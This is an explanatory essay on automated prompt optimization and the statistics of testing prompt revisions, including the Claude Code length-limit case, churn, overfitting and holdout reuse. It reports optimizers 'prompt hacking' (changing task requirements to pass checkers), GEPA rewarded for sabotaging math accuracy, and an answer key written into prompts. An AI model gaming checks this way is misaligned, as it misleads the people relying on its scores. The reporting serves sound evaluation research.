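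The last row shows the opposite result. Vassilyev and colleagues think that step-by-step rules interfered with a task that was really a single judgment. Adding only the comparison of successes and failures to ACE raised that score to 77.8%, well above the full system's 69.8%, so adding more components doesn't always help. On BrowseComp+, ACE and the full system differ by at most two questions out of 150, too few to be evidence of a difference.

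### PrefPO and pairwise preferences

GEPA needs a scorer, and many developers don't have a good one. PrefPO, an optimizer by Singhal and colleagues, needs only a starting prompt and a description of what good output looks like. It picks two prompts at random from a pool and runs both. A judge reads the two sets of outputs without seeing the prompts, chooses the better set and explains what the other lacked. A model then uses that explanation to rewrite the losing prompt, and the new version joins the pool. PrefPO rewrites the loser because the feedback is mostly about its faults, and the new version can overtake the winner.

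Singhal and colleagues compared four optimizers on the nine reasoning tasks, with GPT-4o doing the tasks and GPT-5 writing the revisions. PrefPO averaged 87.5% when its judge was given the correct answers, effectively tied with MIPROv2 at 87.3% and GEPA at 87.0%, while TextGrad averaged 85.0%. Without them, PrefPO averaged 83.9%, barely more than the 82.9% from the existing prompts with worked examples.

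The loss was concentrated in three tasks. In one of them, deciding whom a pronoun refers to, PrefPO without correct answers did no better with 50 training questions than with five. Singhal and colleagues think the judge could not reliably tell which answers were right. Preferences can therefore replace labeled data only where the judge is competent at the task.

They also ran PrefPO and TextGrad on 148 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. After optimization, GPT-4o met every requirement in all 20 test runs for 82.4% of PrefPO's prompts and 84.5% of TextGrad's, a difference well within the margin of error. But many of the new prompts had changed the task. In one, "at least 50" sentences had become "exactly 65", and others banned words that the user had never objected to. Outputs from these prompts can pass the checker without being quite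 what the user asked for.

Singhal and colleagues call this prompt hacking, a form of reward hacking. Their judge found it in 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's. It also flagged 13% of the original, unoptimized prompts, so the absolute rates are probably too high. Instructing PrefPO to make only minimal changes lowered its rate to 31%, but also lowered the share of prompts that passed all 20 runs to 75.7%. The researchers suggest that PrefPO hacks less because it edits only the losing prompt and its changes have less chance to build up, but they did not test this. They acknowledge that only a model checked for hacking.

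### People in the automated loop

OpenAI's tutorial on self-evolving agents, a collaboration with the consultancy Bain, shows two ways of dividing the work between people and models. The agent summarizes sections of a sample drug-approval document. In the manual version, an expert marks each summary good or bad and adds a comment, such as a request for bullet points. When the expert clicks a button, a model writes a new prompt from the ratings and comments, so the expert decides what counts as good without having to write prompts. This continues until more than 80% of the summaries get a positive rating, further rounds bring little improvement, or the known faults are gone.

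In the automated version, people set up four graders in advance. The first checks whether exact chemical names appear in the summary, and the second checks whether it is close to 100 words. The third measures how similar it is to the source, and the fourth uses a judge's rating. A summary is accepted if it passes three of the four graders or if its average score reaches 0.85. Otherwise a model rewrites the prompt, and the agent gets up to three attempts per section.

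The tutorial prints the results for five sections. On the first, the original prompt averaged 0.805 and failed. Its second replacement averaged 0.762 and passed, because at least three graders accepted the summary. The final prompt averaged 0.802 over the three sections it handled. OpenAI concludes that the self-evolving prompt worked, but in this run it never tested the original and final prompts on the same section, so these numbers can't show an improvement.

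The final prompt is also odd because it forbids a summarizer to "paraphrase, summarize, interpret" anything in the source. The likely cause is the instruction to the rewriting model, which asks for prompts that preserve all explicit information without paraphrase or omission. A person wrote that instruction, and the loop could not change it.

The problem in the tutorial's GEPA run was instead incomplete feedback. When a summary was the wrong length, GEPA received only the feedback that it deviated too much from the expected length, not the target or whether the summary was too long or too short. The resulting prompt specifies about 60 words, a length the grader would fail. The code also draws the validation sections from the training set without removing them, although OpenAI says GEPA's prompt is more general because GEPA learned from one dataset and was checked on another.

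OpenAI advises having a person approve new prompts in real use, but the sample code omits both this step and the alert to engineers. If all three attempts fail, the code keeps the newest prompt and moves on to the next section. It saves every version of the prompt, so a developer can restore an earlier one.

A person who read the final prompt before approving it would probably have noticed that it no longer allowed the summarizer to summarize. Other faults are much harder to spot. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, rewarding it for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini do worse on competition mathematics while keeping the task and the answer format intact. GEPA produced the ordinary prompt with a few pieces of trivia mixed in, such as the fact that honey never spoils. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10% because the model ended most replies with the placeholder from the format instruction instead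 of an answer.

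## Testing whether a revision helped

The simplest way to test a revision is to run the old and new prompts on the same tasks, which statisticians call a paired comparison. The revision fixed any task that failed under the old prompt and passes under the new one, and broke any that passed before and fails now. The shoe shop's first revision fixed six of the forty conversations (the unfounded promises) and broke three (the valid claims passed to a colleague), for a net gain of three, or 7.5 percentage points.

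*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives McNemar's test as the standard test for paired results, and it uses only the tasks that flipped. If the revision made no overall difference, each flip would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin toss. Nine tosses split six to three or more unevenly about half the time, so the counts alone are weak evidence that the shop's revision helped. With twenty flips, the split would have to be at least 15 to 5 to be significant at the usual 5% level, meaning a useless revision would produce a split that uneven less than 5% of the time.

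The employee has better evidence than the counts because she read the traces and saw the agent look up orders it had previously ignored. But she saw this only in the conversations she wrote the rule for.

### How many tasks a test needs

To calculate the uncertainty, give each task a value of +1 if the revision fixed it, −1 if the revision broke it, and 0 if the result stayed the same. Let d be the share of tasks that flip and δ the average value, which is the net change in the pass rate. The squared value is 1 for every flip and 0 otherwise, so its average is d and the variance is d − δ². The standard error of the net change over n tasks is therefore

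$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{d-\delta^2}{n}}$$

In the shop's test, d is 0.225, δ is 0.075 and n is 40. The standard error is 7.4 points, about as large as the gain.

Now suppose a revision flips 20% of tasks and lowers the pass rate by three points, which means it fixes 8.5% and breaks 11.5%. With 100 tasks, the standard error is about 4.5 points, so the drop would usually disappear in the noise. A developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level needs

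$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}=\frac{7.85\times 0.1991}{0.0009}\approx 1{,}700$$

tasks. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. Because δ is squared in the denominator, smaller changes quickly become expensive to detect. A six-point drop takes about 430 tasks and a one-point drop nearly 16,000.

These numbers would be higher without pairing, because one prompt might happen to get easier tasks than the other. With pass rates of 80% and 77%, detecting the three-point drop would take about 2,900 separate tasks for each prompt. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a similar saving for 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, where an unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. Kotawala also warns that three common sample-size formulas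 and programs give half the correct number, for example 515 tasks instead of 1,028, if the user applies a textbook adjustment for pairing to their output.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures. A set this small is reasonable early on, when a revision often has a large effect. But if 20% of the tasks switch between passing and failing after a revision, a 50-task test can reliably detect only a change of about 16 percentage points or more. Mature agents may need larger and harder test sets, according to the same guide.

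These calculations all assume that the tasks are independent. If the employee writes ten versions of the same request, they will tend to pass or fail together, so she has less evidence than ten independent tasks would give her. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a reading test in which many questions share a passage. Accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

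### Randomness between runs

Some tasks pass on one run and fail on another with the same prompt, because a model normally picks each token partly at random. If the refund agent handles a particular request correctly 70% of the time, exactly one of two runs will succeed 42% of the time.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this randomness in coding agents. It tested twelve combinations of model, agent software and temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens). Each combination attempted the 500 software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Scores varied even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most probable token. Rounding and the way servers batch requests caused part of this variation.

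An agent run twice at temperature 0 produced the same 93 tokens, then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation between runs, detecting a two-point improvement takes nine runs of the whole test set for each version of the agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. These figures treat the test set's 500 tasks as fixed, so they don't include the uncertainty about how the agent would do on other tasks.

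*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates these two kinds of noise and finds that randomness between runs is usually the larger one in paired comparisons. Developers can reduce it by running each task several times and averaging the results. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical paired comparison with one run per problem needs a difference of about 8 points to be significant. Averaging over many runs lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

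Miller gives a formula that includes both kinds of noise. If each prompt runs K times on every task and both prompts are equally variable, the required number of tasks is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\omega^2+2\sigma^2/K)}{\delta^2}$$

where σ² is the variance between runs on the same task, and ω² is the variance between tasks in how much the revision helps or hurts. Suppose the total variance in the three-point example is 0.20, with 0.15 from randomness between runs and 0.05 from real differences between tasks. Running everything five times lowers the total to 0.08, and the shop then needs about 700 tasks instead of 1,700. But 700 tasks with two prompts and five runs each come to 7,000 rollouts, compared with about 3,500 for a single run on 1,700 tasks. New tasks are therefore the better use of rollouts when the shop has them, and repeated runs are useful when it doesn't.

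Testing conditions can also change the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compared runs of the same Claude model on the same command-line tasks with different limits on computing resources. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limits than with strict ones. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, although they didn't measure this formally. A developer should therefore rerun the old prompt alongside the new one, on the same machines, instead of reusing its earlier score.

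### What an average score hides

A revision that fixes two tasks and breaks none has the same net effect as one that fixes ten and breaks eight. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) counted fixes ("recoveries") and breaks ("regressions") separately and called their sum "churn." They had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller models over at most three rounds, then compared the starting and final prompts on held-out tasks.

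The tasks were solving competition mathematics problems (AIME), removing private details from requests (PUPA), following formatting instructions (IFBench), deciding whether evidence is hearsay, and answering multiple-choice questions in six subjects (MMLU). The last column below gives the result of McNemar's exact test on the reported counts of fixes and breaks, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two were equally likely.

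| Benchmark | Model | Test tasks | Fixed | Broken | Net change, points | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | GPT-4.1 Mini | 30 | 3 | 4 | −3.3 | 1.00 |
| PUPA | GPT-4o-mini | 38 | 7 | 3 | +10.5 | 0.34 |
| PUPA | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +26.3 | 0.002 |
| IFBench | GPT-4o-mini | 42 | 6 | 4 | +4.8 | 0.75 |
| IFBench | GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +23.8 | 0.01 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −2.0 | 1.00 |
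| Hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +2.0 | 1.00 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +2.0 | 0.34 |
| MMLU | GPT-4.1 Mini | 393 | 17 | 8 | +2.3 | 0.11 |

Seven of the nine scores went up, but only two of the gains are larger than chance could easily explain. In five of the nine rows, churn is at least five times the net change.

GPT-5 replaced the one-sentence task description at the start of GPT-4.1 Mini's hearsay prompt with a six-step decision procedure. Accuracy on the 25 validation questions rose from 76% to 96%, but the number of correct answers on the test questions rose only from 35 to 36. Six test answers that had been right were now wrong, so a lawyer who had learned which questions the old prompt handled well would have to learn this again.

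Across the 17 searches that produced an edited prompt, the average gain was 7.9 points on the validation questions and 5.2 on the test questions. Part of that gap probably comes from using the validation questions repeatedly to write and choose prompts.

Some results would have flipped without any edit. When Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt on the 42 IFBench tasks, one result flipped, compared with ten after the edit for the same model. This suggests the edit caused most of those ten flips, but this was a single rerun and used a different starting prompt. Results from agents that take many steps probably vary more between runs than these short answers did.

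Reducing churn does not necessarily improve a prompt. In a small experiment on the hearsay task, telling GPT-5 which questions its last edit had fixed and broken reduced the number of training questions that flipped between right and wrong from 5.2 to 3.1 per round. Test accuracy still fell by more than five points, with or without this information.

Reading the broken tasks one by one may reveal a shared cause that another edit can fix. Developers can also keep a separate regression set of tasks that the agent already handles, for which Anthropic recommends a pass rate close to 100%. Such a set makes damage easier to detect. If the agent consistently passes these tasks under the old prompt, a revision has nothing to fix. When the revision breaks 3% of them, d is therefore only 0.03, and about 250 tasks are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the damage.

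The tasks should cover cases where a behavior is right and cases where it is wrong. When Anthropic tested web search in its chat product, it included questions that needed a search, such as the weather, and questions that didn't, such as who founded Apple. With only the first kind, a prompt that made the model search for everything would have got a perfect score. The shoe shop's tests likewise need both customers who should get a refund and customers who shouldn't.

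### Anthropic's length limit in Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a prompt edit that passed weeks of testing, but that the company withdrew four days after releasing it in April 2026. Anthropic was preparing its coding agent for Claude Opus 4.7, a new model that wrote more than its predecessor. The extra text made the model better at hard problems but used more output tokens, so Anthropic shortened the output through training, product changes, and prompting. The edit added a line to the system prompt that told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail.

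Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks, found no regression in the evaluations it ran, and released it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. It was already investigating complaints that Claude Code had become worse, and it eventually traced them to this line and two unrelated faults (a lower default for reasoning effort and a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning).

During the investigation, engineers ran ablations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. They used a broader set of evaluations than before the release, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line in its 20 April release and said it had hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes.

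Anthropic does not say how many tasks that evaluation had or how many other evaluations showed no drop. With 20 independent evaluations, at least one would show a significant drop by chance about 40% of the time, even if the line were harmless. Both models' scores dropped, which makes chance less likely, though drops on two separate sets of tasks would have been stronger evidence. Withdrawing the line was still sensible, because the main downside was some extra output.

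The earlier tests may have missed the problem because they had no tasks on which the length limit did harm, or too few to detect a drop of this size. Anthropic's decision to use a broader set in future suggests the first explanation. In its guide to evaluations, Anthropic mentions that the first ones for Claude Code covered narrow areas such as concision and file edits. A length limit would probably improve a concision score, and however long a test runs, it can't detect damage to abilities that its tasks don't require.

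The line was a rule about style, but it apparently made the agent worse at programming. A plausible reason is that whatever a model writes between tool calls becomes part of its input for the next step, and a 25-word limit leaves less room to work out a plan or note what it has found. Anthropic does not confirm this explanation, but it fits the company's remark that writing more helped Opus 4.7 with hard problems. If the shoe shop adds "keep replies short" to its prompt, it should rerun its refund tasks as well as count the words.

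Anthropic announced several new controls. It will run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it will continue the ablations. Engineers have new tools for reviewing and auditing prompt changes, and guidance to apply model-specific instructions only to the model they are meant for. More staff will use the exact public version instead of one with experimental features. Any change that might make the agent less capable will go through a waiting period and a gradual rollout.

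### Removing one line at a time

To ablate a prompt line by line, a developer runs the full prompt on a set of tasks, then reruns the same tasks once for each line, with that line removed. The developer compares each rerun with the full prompt's results, task by task. If the pass rate rises when a line is removed, the line was probably hurting performance. If nothing changes, the line may be unnecessary, or it may not apply to any of the tasks.

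Ablating each line of a 50-line prompt on 1,700 tasks takes about 87,000 rollouts. With that many comparisons, two or three lines that have no effect will also appear to matter by chance. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons, which raises the number of tasks needed in the three-point example to about 3,800. A developer can save rollouts by removing ten lines at a time and splitting up only the groups that have an effect, but a helpful line and a harmful one in the same group can cancel out.

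Removing one line at a time can also miss effects that depend on several lines. Suppose the rule about looking up the order appears twice in the shop's prompt. Deleting either copy changes nothing, so both appear useless, but deleting both brings back the unfounded promises. A 50-line prompt has 1,225 pairs of lines, too many to test, so developers have to choose the combinations that seem likely to interact. Lines added in the same release are an obvious place to start, because Anthropic's length limit did its damage in combination with other changes.

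### Releasing a prompt gradually

In a gradual rollout, a small, randomly chosen share of users gets the new prompt first. The developer compares their results with everyone else's and increases the share if nothing looks wrong. This tests the prompt in situations missing from the test set, such as when the shop's customers write in Polish, and limits the harm if the revision is bad.

Each customer sees only one prompt, so the comparison is no longer paired and needs more data. Suppose the shop gives the new prompt to 10% of its 4,000 weekly conversations, and the complaint rate in that group rises from 10% to 13%. After one week, the difference is only about 1.9 standard errors, just short of significance. After four weeks, it is about 3.8. Anthropic warns that comparisons on live traffic can take days or weeks. Checking the numbers every day and stopping at the first significant result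 would be faster, but it would raise the false alarm rate above the intended 5%.

The shop also has to choose which measures to compare, because the complaint rate could fall while the agent gives money away. Comparing the share of conversations that end in a refund would show this, and someone could then read a sample of the refunds from both groups.

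## Overfitting to the test examples

A prompt can overfit its examples in two ways. The author may have added content that helps only with those tasks, such as a line about weddings in the shop's prompt. Or the author may have tried several versions and kept one that scored well by chance. If the employee writes seven versions and picks the one with the highest validation score, she favors versions whose rollouts happened to go well, even if none of them contains anything specific to the examples. Someone reading the prompt can spot the first kind of overfitting but not the second.

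### Picking the luckiest prompt

Suppose an agent's task scores range from 0 to 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.29. The average over 24 tasks then has a standard error of 0.29/√24, or about 0.06. If seven prompts are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest of the seven averages will typically be 1.35 standard errors too high. The top-scoring prompt therefore looks about 0.08 better than it is, and a developer could report an eight-point improvement even though that prompt is no better than the other six.

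The errors are correlated because all seven prompts are tested on the same 24 tasks. An easy set of tasks raises every score without changing which prompt scores highest. If the correlation is 0.4, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − 0.4), which reduces it to about 0.06.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula that also covers prompts of unequal quality. When a developer picks the best-looking of K candidates, the expected overstatement is

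$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured gains, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ_K is the average highest value among K draws from a standard normal distribution. (A further term is zero on average if the selection tasks are fresh.) For seven equally good prompts, h² is 0 and the formula gives the 0.08 above. If real differences make up half the variance, σ rises to about 0.084 and the overstatement falls to about 0.06. In that case the winner is also truly about 0.06 better than the average candidate, so choosing by a noisy score is still worthwhile. The mistake is to report the winning score as an estimate of future performance.

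κ grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.35 for seven prompts to 2.5 for a hundred. Quadrupling the validation set halves the noise and, if the prompts are equally good, halves the overstatement too.

Many refinement loops keep only revisions that appear to help, which makes the bias worse when most revisions are harmful. Suppose a revision lowers the true score by 6 points, and the noise in measuring its effect also has a standard deviation of 6 points. The revision will look like an improvement 16% of the time. When it does, the measured gain will average about 3 points, and the developer will think the prompt is slightly better when it is actually 6 points worse.

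A separate test set removes this bias. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes removing it as the test set's only purpose in prompt engineering, rather than stopping the model from learning the training data. That is right for someone who writes a few prompts and compares them, but a prompt optimizer can also copy training data into the prompt, so its users have to worry about both problems.

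### A research agent with an answer key in its prompt

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, tried to tell the two problems apart. Their agent answers questions by searching a fixed collection of news articles and writing a report with citations. An orchestrator plans the work and a researcher does the searching, and each has its own system prompt. Lumer and colleagues used GEPA, the optimizer that revises prompts after reading traces, to improve both prompts. The agent ran on GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 was the reflector.

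A report with a wrong answer got a reward of zero. Otherwise the reward was a weighted average of four checks: whether the links worked, whether the cited pages were relevant, whether they supported the specific claims, and whether the citations were numbered properly. Judges scored relevance and support.

The researchers used 24 tasks for training, 24 for validation and 500 for the held-out test. No topic appeared in more than one set, so an answer copied from a training task would be useless on the test. They ran the whole search three times with different random seeds.

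| Search | Validation gain | Held-out gain | 95% interval for held-out gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.051 to 0.107 | 0.123 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.104 to 0.156 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.086 to 0.140 | 0.034 |

Scores on new topics did improve, by 0.107 on average, but the validation scores overstated every gain. In the first search, which Lumer and colleagues analyzed most closely, the gain on the validation set was 2.6 times the true gain. On the test, the new prompts raised the score on 287 tasks and lowered it on 147. Many of the largest losses occurred because the new prompt makes the agent put its answer first, and the agent sometimes committed to a wrong answer where it had previously hedged.

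The winning prompts from that search also contained an answer key. Sections such as "Known Benchmark Facts" listed training questions with their answers and source addresses, including a policy date for a central bank. The key made up 52% of the orchestrator's prompt and 39% of the researcher's. GEPA's reflector has instructions to record task-specific facts, so this is roughly the expected result.

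Lumer and colleagues tested whether the answer key explained the inflated validation score by running the starting and winning prompts on the 24 training questions, where the key should help most. The winning prompt scored 0.090 higher, close to its gain on new topics. On 96 new questions about the training topics, it gained 0.071 where the key covered the topic and 0.154 where the key did not. They conclude that the memorized answers did not help and may have hurt performance.

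That test is weaker than it sounds. If scores varied as much as they did on the main test, 24 questions give a 95% interval of about −0.04 to 0.22, which includes the validation gain of 0.202. But the study's design supports the same conclusion. The reflector learned from training tasks, and the validation tasks covered other topics, so a list of training answers could hardly have raised the validation score.

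Luck can explain the gap. The reported spreads imply a correlation of about 0.4 between the two prompts' scores on the same test task, so picking the best of seven similar prompts would add roughly 0.06 to the gap. The sampling error of a gain measured on 24 tasks is also about 0.06, for a total of 0.12. The runner-up scored 0.867 on validation and the winner 0.874, so the choice between them was close to random.

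The key may also have failed to raise the score because the agent answered about 22 of the 24 training questions correctly with either prompt, and most of the room for improvement was in the citations. If an agent often gets facts wrong and the same questions keep coming up, a memorized answer could raise its score a good deal until the fact changes. The prompt would then supply a wrong answer. Lumer and colleagues expect more memorization in narrow fields with few recurring names.

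### Itemized feedback and the recipe without the answers

In another experiment, Lumer and colleagues varied the feedback and scoring that GEPA received. The usual feedback named each check and quoted the judges' reasons for the weakest citations. One variant replaced all of this with a single overall score. They ran each setup twice and rescored the resulting prompts on the same 120 held-out tasks.

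| Feedback and scoring during the search | Validation gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| Itemized feedback, fine-grained scores | +0.118 | +0.075 |
| Itemized feedback, three-level scores | +0.150 | +0.079 |
| Itemized feedback, each report scored three times | +0.109 | +0.059 |
| Single overall score | +0.040 | −0.021 |

A reflector given only a score of 0.6 has no information about what was wrong with the report, while one given the comment "the cited page does not support this figure" can write a rule about checking figures. This explanation is plausible, but two searches per setup are too few to support the paper's claim that itemized feedback is "the causal ingredient". With the single score, one search found no prompt it could accept, and the other found one that did better on validation but worse on the held-out tasks, so the negative average comes from that one prompt. Lumer and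 colleagues themselves call the comparison directional.

They also expect repeated scoring to shrink the gap between validation and held-out gains, but here the gap was about 0.05 with three scorings and 0.04 with one. Scoring a report three times averages out only the judge's inconsistency, not the agent's randomness or the noise from having few tasks.

To find out how much of the improvement came from rules a person could have written, the researchers removed the answer key from the winning prompts, along with two citation examples that contained answers. Under the remaining rules, the agent should give the answer first, attach one claim to each citation, check that the page supports the claim, cite only pages in the collection, and number the sources in order.

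On 100 held-out tasks, this recipe scored 0.047 higher than the starting prompt, or 57% of the full prompt's gain of 0.083. The 95% interval is −0.011 to +0.106, so the recipe may have no effect or produce the entire gain. Lumer and colleagues call the recipe hand-written, although they made it by deleting text from GEPA's prompt. The result is evidence that the useful part of that prompt can be written as ordinary rules, but a person starting from scratch might not have thought of them.

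The study covers one agent, one type of task and one collection of news articles. The agent, the reflector and the judges were all OpenAI models. One author also judged 48 claims and citations and agreed with the judges on about 80% of them. A judge from another company still found a gain on a sample of 12 tasks. Lumer and colleagues regard these as spot checks. They consider three searches too few to estimate how large the gap usually is, and they did not test a larger validation set. Their method also does not stop an optimizer from memorizing. They suggest telling the reflector not to write task-specific values into the prompt, or subtracting points for overlap with the training questions.

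### Prompts that grow and stop transferring

Held-out tasks can also be too similar to the training tasks. A shop that tests its prompt on new customers from the same ordinary week won't learn how well the prompt works during the Christmas rush. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, study prompts that work on new examples of the training task but do badly on harder or related tasks. They attribute this to prompts growing longer while their rules become narrower. In a counting task, for example, counting tomatoes as vegetables is a narrower rule than listing every item before counting.

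They define a prompt's inefficiency as

$$\mathcal{I}(p) = |p| \cdot (1-\bar{s}(p))$$

where |p| is its length in tokens and s̄ is the average share of inputs to which its rules apply. A long prompt of broad rules scores low, and so does a short prompt with one narrow rule. Nobody can calculate s̄ exactly, so their optimizer, TextReg, has a model estimate whether each edit made the rules narrower.

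Before an edit, TextReg discards feedback that is only about style or about one example, and it gives more weight to rules that also appeared in earlier feedback. After the edit, it checks whether the prompt grew by more than 20% or became narrower. If so, it steers the next edit toward a more compact or more general version, but it doesn't block a long or specialized rule that the task needs.

Fu and colleagues tuned prompts on two kinds of puzzle with three objects. In one, the model puts objects in order from clues, and in the other, it follows a series of swaps. They then tested the prompts on the same kinds of puzzle with seven objects. They compared TextReg with TextGrad, which revises prompts from written criticism, and REVOLVE, which also tracks how answers change between rounds. The table averages results across both kinds of puzzle and two small open models.

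| Optimizer | Tokens at start | Tokens after 12 rounds | Accuracy at start | Accuracy after 3 rounds | Accuracy after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 41 | 351 | 42.0% | 43.0% | 39.8% |
| REVOLVE | 41 | 131 | 42.0% | 45.4% | 43.9% |
| TextReg | 41 | 160 | 42.0% | 47.5% | 47.0% |

TextGrad's prompt grew to more than eight times its original length and performed slightly worse than the original. But TextGrad did best on new three-object puzzles, scoring 92.2% and 89.8% on the two kinds, compared with 91.5% and 86.0% for TextReg. A developer with an ordinary held-out test set would therefore have chosen TextGrad's prompts.

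Prompt length alone doesn't explain the difference, since REVOLVE's prompts were shorter than TextReg's and still did worse. Adding a length penalty to TextGrad helped only a little. TextGrad averaged 53.3% across the five-object and seven-object puzzles and four test models, compared with 55.5% for TextGrad with the penalty and 60.2% for TextReg.

TextReg makes about twice as many calls as TextGrad to the model that writes revisions, and its advantage looks smaller when the number of calls is similar. Fu and colleagues gave TextGrad a similar number by letting it choose among eight rewrites each round. This raised TextGrad's average to 57.9%, closing two thirds of the difference.

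Most of the tests changed the model as well as the puzzle. The prompts came from searches with Qwen2.5-7B, and Llama-3-8B then scored 48.3% on the seven-object swap puzzles with TextReg's prompts and 38.0% with TextGrad's. When the search also used Llama-3-8B, the scores were 50.8% and 47.6%. Much of the apparent poor transfer to harder puzzles may therefore be poor transfer to another model, which still matters to a developer who expects to replace the model. Fu and colleagues worked mainly with short reasoning problems and left agent instructions for future research.

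### Why a short prompt can generalize from little data

Despite these problems, tuning a prompt on a few dozen examples can work because a short prompt has little room to memorize them, whereas a neural network with billions of adjustable weights can memorize a small dataset. Statistical theory quantifies this difference by counting the possible prompts or weight settings.

Suppose the employee writes K prompts before looking at any data, then measures their error rates on m tasks. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prompt's true error rate exceeds its measured one by no more than

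$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln K+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

For ten prompts, 200 tasks and a 90% guarantee, this margin is about 11 percentage points. With a thousand prompts it rises to only 15, because the formula uses the logarithm of K, the number of prompts.

A prompt optimizer can write any text, so K would be astronomically large. The solution is to give each possible prompt a probability in advance and replace ln K with −ln P(p). Prompts that were likely from the start get a small margin, and unlikely ones get a large margin. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, obtain P from a language model, which assigns a probability to any piece of text. They first give that model a short description of the task, so that sensible prompts for the task become more likely. The general formula is known as a PAC-Bayes bound, and in its standard form, for a single prompt, it is

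$$R(p) \le \hat{R}(p)+\sqrt{\frac{-\ln P(p)+\ln(m/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where R is the true error rate and R̂ the measured one.

Madras and colleagues tuned prompts for deciding whether an online comment is hate speech. One search produced "Is this hate speech?", to which the language model gave a probability of about 1 in 37 million. Another search, which optimized only for accuracy, produced a 30-word question listing race, religion and other characteristics, with a probability of about 1 in 10³⁶. With 200 examples and a 90% guarantee, the formula gives a margin of 0.25 for the short prompt and 0.48 for the long one.

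The long prompt had the lower error on the training examples, 8.7% against 13.1%, but the higher error on the test, 14.1% against 11.2%. Overfitting would produce this pattern, but the 95% intervals for all the test errors overlap, so it could easily be due to chance.

The guarantee is also very loose. Using a somewhat different version of the formula, Madras and colleagues could guarantee only that the short prompt's error rate was at most 46.8%, while its measured test error was 11.2%. They don't consider this limit tight enough to be useful on its own. Getting below 50% with only 150 to 300 examples is still progress, because such formulas often give uninformative limits above 100% for small datasets.

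The argument is most useful as an explanation. A short, natural instruction can't contain much information about particular examples, so if it does well on them, it has probably captured something about the task. The formula gives a huge margin to an answer key, which nobody could have predicted without seeing the examples, and to any prompt of several thousand words. A prompt with a large margin can still work on new tasks. The 3,600 words that GEPA wrote for the research agent improved its reports on new topics, but only the held-out test could show this. The formula also assumes that future tasks resemble the examples, so it doesn't account for a change like the one from three objects to seven.

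### How repeated use wears out a held-out set

A held-out test set is trustworthy only while its results don't influence the prompt. Suppose the employee tests a revision on it, sees the score drop, and tries something else. Her next prompt depends partly on those tasks, even if she has never read one. After thirty rounds, she has used the test set as a second validation set. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, describes this in machine learning competitions, where teams' scores on a public leaderboard keep rising after their models have stopped improving. He warns that a company's internal benchmark can become unreliable in the same way.

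A large test set doesn't prevent overfitting. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) reports a simulation in which an analyst had 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 variables. All the data was random, so no method could predict the labels of new examples with more than 50% accuracy. The analyst looked for variables that seemed related to the label in the training data, kept those with the same relationship in the held-out data, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on both datasets and 50% on fresh data. The held-out score was too high because the analyst had already used that data to choose the variables. A developer who tests fifty prompt lines on the held-out set, keeps those that seem to help, and reports the final score on the same set makes the same mistake.

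Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the held-out data. For each question, such as a prompt's average score, it does the following:

1. Calculate the average on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold (0.04 in their experiment) plus a little random noise, return the training average.
3. Otherwise, return the held-out average with random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
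4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

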